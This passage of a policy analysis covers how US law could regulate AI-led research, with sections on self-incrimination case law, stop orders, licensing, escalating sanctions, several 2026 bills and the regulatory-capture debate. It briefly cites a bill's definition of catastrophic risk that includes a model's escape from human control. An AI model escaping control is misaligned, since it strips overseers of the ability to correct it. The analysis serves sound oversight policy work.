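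Three years later, in *California v. Byers*, the Court upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names and addresses. The vote was five to four, and no opinion had a majority. Four of the five justices who upheld the law stressed that it applied to all drivers, that most accidents involve no crime, and that its purpose was to settle claims for damage rather than convict people.

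Requiring every frontier developer to report how it uses AI would resemble the law in *Byers*, as long as most of the research was legal. Requiring anyone who holds a banned model to register it would be much closer to *Marchetti*. If Congress made a very common form of automated research illegal, even a general reporting law could start to resemble a register of suspects.

Most of the companies involved could not refuse in either case, because only people have the privilege against self-incrimination. Under *Braswell*, the employee in charge of a company's records cannot refuse to produce them either, but prosecutors may not tell the jury that the employee handed them over.

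| Who has to respond | What the law demands | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A company | A report on how much of its research AI leads | No |
| An employee in charge of records | Company records that already exist | No |
| An executive | A statement of what they personally knew | Yes, if a truthful answer could incriminate them |
| A researcher working alone | Registration of a banned model | Probably, if possessing it is already a crime |

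If the executive refuses to answer, the company still has to. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a company must appoint someone who can supply its information without incriminating themselves.

The Constitution would therefore be a small obstacle to compulsory reports from frontier developers, but the incentive to hide things would be a larger one. Executives who cannot stop a report can still decide what the company measures, and they may avoid measuring anything that could send them to prison. Even a report about an accident can lead investigators to other matters, as Thomas Butler's report of missing plague vials did.

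Congress could offset this by promising that prosecutors would not use a report, or any evidence it led them to, against the people who made it. The Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that this protection is enough to let the government compel testimony. But the protection can make a later prosecution very difficult. In 1987, Congress made such a promise to Oliver North, a former White House aide, who then testified about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because prosecutors had not shown that their witnesses were unaffected by his testimony. A guilty executive could exploit the same rule by reporting early and in great detail.

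### Punishing concealment and defiance

To compare ways of combining the two approaches, suppose a developer's quarterly review finds that its newest model leads 60% of its research, up from 30% three months earlier. The share rose because each team gave the AI a little more of its work, without any executive deciding on it. Under a criminal ban on AI-led research, the company would have to either hide the result or confess, stop at once and hope for leniency.

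Congress could instead leave the research legal and punish only people who lie to the regulator, destroy records or defy an order to stop. Federal law already punishes false statements to an agency with up to five years in prison, and destroying records to obstruct an agency's work with up to 20, the same maximum as in S. 5493. The main new crime would be defying a stop order. Khanna's proposed crime of disabling safeguards would also fit, since it too punishes interference with oversight.

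Under this system, nobody in the example has committed a crime when the review comes in. The company reports the 60%, and the regulator asks who chooses the experiments and how carefully people check them. If the regulator finds the checks inadequate, it can order the company to require a person's approval before AI agents start training runs. An executive who reads the order and lets unapproved runs continue commits a crime, as does a manager who changes the 60% to 40% in the report. A prosecutor could prove either case with the order, the company's logs and a few emails, without having to show what anyone expected the model to become.

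The weakness is that the research stays legal until the regulator issues the order. The model's share of the work had doubled in the three months before the report, so a regulator that took another three months to read it and decide what to do would be acting on badly outdated figures.

### Licences backed by prison

Licensing requires approval before research begins. Britain licenses embryo research and can imprison people who do it without a licence, and Congress could do the same for AI-led research. A licence might let AI agents run experiments but require a new application before they led more than half of the company's work.

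Licensing gives companies a stronger incentive to disclose, because they have to describe their plans to get permission. Applicants would still try to make their plans look safe, but the self-incrimination problem would mostly disappear because they would be describing work they had not yet done.

The company in the example has exceeded its licence without meaning to. If the law punishes only people who knowingly work outside a licence, the company could respond to the review by cutting back the agents' work and applying for a new licence, and no one would have committed a crime. Managers who read the review and changed nothing would be knowingly breaking the law from that day. A rule giving companies 10 days to report a breach, as pilots have, would make the choice easier.

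But the regulator would have to define "leading" research precisely enough to enforce the licence requirement, and it would need enough staff to decide on applications quickly. If each application took six months, companies would have a reason to classify their research as exempt.

### Penalties that rise with each breach

A regulator can also start gently and become stricter if a company doesn't cooperate. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator handles most cases at the base, through persuasion. If that fails, it moves up through warnings, civil fines and prosecution to suspending and finally revoking a licence, and it moves back down when the company starts to comply. The possibility of severe penalties makes the persuasion credible. Ayres and Braithwaite base their argument partly on game theory.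 If regulator and company deal with each other repeatedly, a regulator that cooperates with honest companies and retaliates against cheats can get better results than one that always punishes or always trusts.

In the example, the regulator would first ask the company for a plan to restore human control. If the next quarterly report showed no improvement, the regulator would impose a fine, and after another quarter without improvement it would issue a stop order. The company would face criminal charges only if it ignored that order. This approach fits research on corporate crime, which found that combinations of measures worked more consistently than single ones.

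Escalating through the pyramid is also slow. Two quarters would pass before the stop order, the same time it took for Claude's role in Anthropic's research to grow from negligible to substantial. Ayres and Braithwaite treat persuasion as the usual starting point, but a regulator facing a risk of irreversible harm would need the power to skip it. The threat of closure at the top of the pyramid also has to be credible. If a government thinks that closing one of its few leading developers would give China an advantage, the developer may guess that the government will never do it.

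### Three bills and Amodei's plan

Most of the leading proposals in late 2026 combine disclosure and monitoring with a power to stop dangerous work. According to their sponsors and news reports, none would make automating AI research a crime in itself.

| Proposal | Closest combination | Who checks | Effect on the company in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government standards with stop orders | Government evaluators inside companies | CAISI could require more human oversight |
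| MONITOR Act | Licensing | Independent verification organisations | It would need approval to release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure with stop orders | Independent verification organisations | The government could intervene only if the model seemed dangerous |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testing with a power to block training | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The model might have to wait before helping to build a successor |

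Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that only the first of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, deals directly with self-improving AI. It would let CAISI make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could use the second power to ban fully automated research without Congress having to define it. Evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as public release, so a company could not avoid testing by keeping a model to itself. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, described civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

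The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Until then, the government could halt a model in an emergency but would have few of the routine inspections that might reveal that an emergency existed.

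Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, in effect putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. In his September piece, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said the law should require them. If the approval requirement covers only release, the company in the example could keep using its model for research without seeking approval.

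The FRONTIER Act relies most on disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In that version, the commerce secretary could issue a stop order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order would bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

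The fine for one violation lasting a year would reach $3.65 billion, which might not deter a company that expected to earn hundreds of billions by being first. The threat of prosecution would therefore matter most once the person responsible had received an order and could not claim confusion about the law.

But in the example, the secretary might never be able to issue an order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons, certain serious crimes committed without human oversight, or escape from human control. A model that leads 60% of a company's research does not meet this definition unless it also does something dangerous or seems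 about to.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, but unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws.

Dario Amodei's position moved towards stricter rules during the year. In June he called for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated research, and thought more aggressive regulation might become necessary later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he wanted companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

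The waiting period would have the most effect if AI made research very fast. If a developer took six months to build each much stronger model, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about half. If automation cut the building time to one month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. However fast the AI worked, no developer could complete more than about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day one. But older models could keep working during the wait. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much stronger" model, so evaluators would have to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

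In the example, the company would have to wait only if its newest model was much stronger than the last. It could use the wait to work out why its teams had handed over so much of their research.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The charge is that a large company is asking for rules that suit it and burden its competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. A developer with billions in revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors, and withstand a 90-day delay, more easily than a start-up can. If every company has to wait, the leader may also keep its lead.

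Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives the charge some support. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it read as though Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. He thought the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model.

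The Institute for Security and Technology found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's June blueprint, including tests for severe risks and third-party audits, depended on methods that do not yet exist. Because these requirements cannot yet be enforced, a company gives up little by supporting them.

One reply is that the strictest duties would fall on the companies asking for them. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, continuous independent assessment would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up would face few of these costs. This reply addresses the complaint about small competitors better than the one about weak rules, since a large company can also benefit from regulation that is easy to satisfy.

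Groups outside the industry also support regulation. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and federal rules that left states free to go further. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition urged Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards.

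The terms of a law are better evidence of regulatory capture than who supports it. A company that wanted weak oversight would try to choose its own evaluator. Anthropic's June framework would limit this by creating a system to rate and assign evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would also override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. The coalition's demand for binding government standards is a stricter test, which the SAFE AI Act would meet but the revised FRONTIER Act would not.
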